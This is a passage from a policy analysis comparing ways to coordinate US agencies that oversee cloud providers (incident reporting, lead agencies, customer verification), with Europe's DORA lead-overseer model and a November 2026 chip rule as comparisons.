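| Front door | Agreements under CIRCIA for reports similar enough to CISA's; a new statute to cover all agencies | Repeated filing of the same facts | Each agency's own test, extra questions and security assessments |
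| Binding overseer | A statute making its decisions binding, with changes to other agencies' laws where they clash | Repeated filing, inconsistent definitions and repeated assessments | Duties with different purposes, such as informing investors |

Congress could name one agency the "primary and sole recipient" of critical-infrastructure incident reports, an option the Congressional Research Service describes. The provider in the earlier stolen-password example could then submit one report instead of writing separately to FedRAMP, CISA and each affected agency. Any Form 8-K would still be a separate, public filing.

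Congress can also give an agency a say in another's decisions without putting it in charge. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), ranks these arrangements from weak to strong. At the weak end, the Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies when it registers a pesticide. For some pesticide rules, it must publish two other departments' comments along with its own response. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydropower projects, it must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties, in which case it must publish its reasons. The strongest arrangement gives each agency a veto.

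The hydropower model would be a good way to handle the tension between Commerce and the FTC over old identity records. The FTC could recommend a date by which providers must delete them, and Commerce would have to adopt it or publish findings that the date conflicted with its legal duties. Providers would have one rule to follow, and the FTC would not need to be the lead agency on any other issue.

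### The case for leaving several agencies in place

Freeman and Rossi use the term "shared regulatory space" for areas where Congress has given several agencies power over the same problem. They accept that merging agencies sometimes makes sense, but argue that coordination is often more promising. Their reasons are that Congress rarely agrees to a merger, the president cannot carry out a large one alone, and a merger may simply turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one.

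Freeman and Rossi's main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from more than 40 agencies after the September 11 attacks. Arguments over who handled drug trafficking continued, and GAO concluded that they could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi call it "highly debatable" whether the merger made the government more efficient or effective.

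The department's recent cybersecurity rules support their doubts. CISA and the Coast Guard answer to the same secretary, but the Coast Guard still declined to use CISA's proposed definition of an incident. The Congressional Research Service points out that the secretary could direct them to align their rules. A single chain of command makes such an order easier to give, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will give it.

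*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) treats overlap and coordination as separate matters, and traces the harm that resulted when Congress confused the two while restructuring bank regulation. Agencies can coordinate well or not at all, whether or not their duties overlap, so removing one agency's powers does not make the remaining agencies share information.

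Overlap can also be a safeguard. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), borrowing from engineering the idea that a backup keeps a system working when one part fails. If two agencies each miss one dangerous incident in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one incident in a hundred.

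Cloud regulators' mistakes are often not independent. If CISA and FedRAMP both rely on a provider to report a break-in and the provider never notices it, both miss it. A second copy of the same report therefore adds little safety. A report from a bank or hospital that found the damage itself adds more, because it does not depend on the provider noticing the break-in.

Separate agencies have been a useful backup when one is delayed, though. The bank regulators and the SEC have had reporting rules in force for years, while CISA's rule was still unfinished in November 2026. If Congress had required incident reports to go only to CISA in 2022 and suspended the other rules, bank regulators and investors could have gone more than four years without required reports.

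### The case for clear responsibility

Freeman and Rossi also list the drawbacks of shared power. Companies may have to follow inconsistent rules, agencies may work with only part of the information, and Congress and the public find several agencies harder to monitor than one. In the worst case, no agency acts. These drawbacks are greatest where a danger affects a whole system and no agency is responsible for all of it. Banks' common dependence on a few cloud providers fits that description, since the Treasury found in 2023 that no financial regulator could collect data on the entire sector.

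Naming a lead agency gives Congress someone to question when rules overlap. GAO hopes the White House's promised implementation plans for its cyber strategy will identify clear lead agencies and responsibilities. But a lead agency without enough power can be blamed for failures it could not prevent. The National Cyber Director has made limited progress on harmonizing rules partly because the office has to persuade regulators whose rules it does not control.

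Commerce has been the clear lead on customer verification since 2021, but the rule is still unfinished, even though Congress knows which agency to ask about the delay.

Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may also "muddy lines of executive accountability" and make executive agencies more independent of the president. Shah sees presidential involvement as a remedy. The Harmonization Committee in S. 1875 would provide some, because its leader would be the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House.

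Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, describes a lasting choice between combining decisions and splitting them among agencies. The European Union has tried some of each with cloud providers.

### Europe's lead overseer

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how European financial firms manage technology risk. It also puts their most important technology suppliers under direct oversight. Three European Supervisory Authorities share this work: the European Banking Authority (EBA), one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities and markets.

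Each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, which national regulators collect and pass to the European authorities. The authorities then assess suppliers against six quantitative and five qualitative criteria, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025). The criteria measure how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, how far critical functions rely on it, and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities make a final decision on whether to list it. A supplier that isn't listed can apply to be added.

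Each critical supplier gets one lead overseer. The law assigns this role to the authority whose firms hold the largest share of the total assets of the supplier's financial customers, as Advisera's *Article 31* sets out. Suppose a provider serves banks with €6 trillion in assets, insurers with €2 trillion and investment funds with €1 trillion. The EBA would lead, even if the provider earned more from the insurers.

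In practice the formula has not divided the work among the authorities. The EBA became lead overseer for all 19 suppliers designated in November 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The three authorities had already pooled their staff under one director in October 2024, so a supplier would have dealt with much the same team whichever authority led.

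The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon and Google, Microsoft's Irish company and Oracle's Dutch one. It also includes IBM and SAP, which sell cloud services too, and data center owners, telephone companies and consultancies, but not specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 said such developers were likely to qualify in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

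The lead overseer can demand information, open investigations, inspect a supplier and charge it fees that cover the full cost of oversight. A supplier that fails to answer a formal demand for information faces penalty payments. But the overseer's recommendations for fixing problems are not binding. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that a supplier that rejects one must give its reasons, and that the overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, Article 42 of DORA lets national regulators order the supplier's financial customers to suspend or end their use of its service.

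Other authorities keep much of their work:

- **National financial regulators** still supervise each bank and insurer, including how it manages suppliers. They also lend staff to the teams that examine the suppliers.
- **National cybersecurity authorities** still supervise cloud providers under a separate EU law, known as NIS2. The lead overseer must take account of that law and consult these authorities where necessary, according to Advisera's *Article 35*.
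- **Financial firms** remain responsible for their contracts, backup plans and incident management.

DORA has therefore done more to add a layer of oversight than to remove one. A provider has one main contact for questions about its services to European finance, which is simpler than having three. But this oversight does not cover the provider's services to hospitals or game studios, and the provider still answers to the cybersecurity authorities. Even within finance, the European authorities were still studying in 2025 whether to centralize incident reporting further.

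Providers might save some work on audits. Morgan Lewis expects them to argue that official oversight should reassure their customers, and fewer banks could then ask to inspect the same controls. A bank that accepted this argument too readily would take a risk, because it remains responsible for its choice of supplier.

The registers may be Europe's clearest advantage over the United States. They let authorities see which financial firms depend on which providers, information the Treasury lacked in 2023. American regulators could require similar registers without appointing a lead overseer, but they would need to agree on a common format and share the results.

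It is too early to know whether the system makes outages rarer, since the authorities planned their first year of examinations for 2026. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even with European subsidiaries on the list. Location matters because outages can begin outside Europe, as Amazon's did in Northern Virginia in October 2025. Britain gave similar powers to three regulators jointly instead of appointing a lead, and in January 2026 the three signed an agreement to cooperate with the European authorities.

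### Who wrote the November 2026 chip rule?

The agency that issues a rule may not have written it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the US rule on remote access to advanced chips and will decide license applications. But its press release of November 15, 2026 describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff.

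This can be read as a success for coordination. Officials outside Commerce contributed to a rule that Commerce had the legal power to issue, and Congress did not have to transfer authority between agencies. A data center operator follows one rule and applies to one bureau for a license.

It also makes responsibility harder to trace. A company that wants to know whether ten small customers count together toward the chip threshold must ask the bureau, but the officials who chose the wording work elsewhere. If the rule fails, Commerce can blame the Treasury and the National Security Council for how it was written, and they can blame Commerce for how it was enforced. A law naming Commerce as lead for customer verification might not change who makes the decisions.

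The Treasury's involvement also did not align the chip rule's headquarters test with the ownership test in the Treasury's own sanctions rules. Different tests may be justified because the rules have different aims, but shared drafting helps providers only if the drafters also try to reuse definitions.

### Who would add the fewest reporting lines?

Commerce, CISA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director could each plausibly lead customer verification. One way to compare them is to count the reporting lines, or duties to send one kind of report to one agency, that each would add or remove. The comparison assumes that the lead runs Commerce's 2024 identification program, under which providers keep customers' records and send the government a yearly certification.

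The effect depends on the provider. A large, publicly listed provider that sells to federal agencies and rents out advanced chips abroad already deals with FedRAMP, the SEC, the Treasury's sanctions office and the Bureau of Industry and Security, and will also deal with CISA once that agency's rule takes effect. A small private firm that rents out graphics processors in Virginia and has no federal customers may report only to the sanctions office, and only when it freezes property or rejects a transaction.

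| Lead for customer verification | Existing lines removed | Lines added | New agency for the large provider? | New agency for the small firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| CISA | 0 | 1 | No, once its incident rule takes effect | Yes, unless that rule covers the firm |
| Treasury | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| National Cyber Director | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

None of the four would eliminate an existing filing, because the yearly certification covers only whether a provider's identity checks work. It cannot replace a report that the provider froze a particular customer's account, an application to supply chips to a particular company, or a report of a break-in.

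The Treasury does slightly better than the others because sanctions apply to every American firm. That advantage could disappear if the Treasury gave the program to an office other than the one that handles sanctions. The National Cyber Director does worst, since providers do not report to that office. If the director only coordinated, some other agency would have to receive the certification, and the total would be the same.

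A lead agency with more power could prevent some future duplication. If CISA led, for example, one report could cover both a break-in and the customer suspected of it. But providers would probably write their incident reports more cautiously if the agency receiving them could also fine them for failing to check the suspect's identity.

### Costs, expertise and congressional committees

Changing the agency in charge would itself be expensive. The new lead would need staff, money and computer systems, and providers would have to rewrite procedures that already work. FedRAMP's latest overhaul involves only one program, yet providers have until February 2028 to finish adapting to rules released in June 2026. An agency with binding authority over all cybersecurity regulation would have to deal with the 117 rules in GAO's inventory.

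A single lead agency might also know less about each industry than the agencies it replaced or overruled. The Congressional Research Service warns that putting distinct fields under one regulator could produce inadequate rules for some of them. It adds that CISA had limited resources in 2025 and 2026, and that giving a lead agency more work without more resources could be worse than the current fragmentation. Customer verification would need people who understand foreign company ownership, advanced chips and the abuse of rented servers, and those people now work in different agencies.

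Congress has its own reasons to resist a single lead agency. Its committees oversee particular agencies, so moving a power between agencies can shift influence from one committee to another. In the Senate, for example, the Banking Committee handles export controls, while the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee oversees CISA. Freeman and Rossi note that agencies and the interest groups around them also defend existing arrangements. Congress left the securities and futures regulators separate after the 2008 financial crisis, despite proposals to merge them. The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security seemed possible only because of the sense of emergency after September 11.

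These objections are strongest against a lead agency that could bind the other regulators. A single place to send incident reports would leave each regulator's powers, specialists and congressional committee in place, so it should meet less resistance. CISA is the obvious candidate to run it because it already has a reporting system and a statute that lets it make agreements with other agencies.

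Customer verification is also easier to assign than most of these duties, because no agency yet runs such a program for cloud providers. The president could probably transfer the work from Commerce by amending the 2021 order, which relies on the president's emergency powers. If Congress or the White House wants a different lead agency, switching would be cheaper before Commerce finishes its rule and providers build their systems around it.
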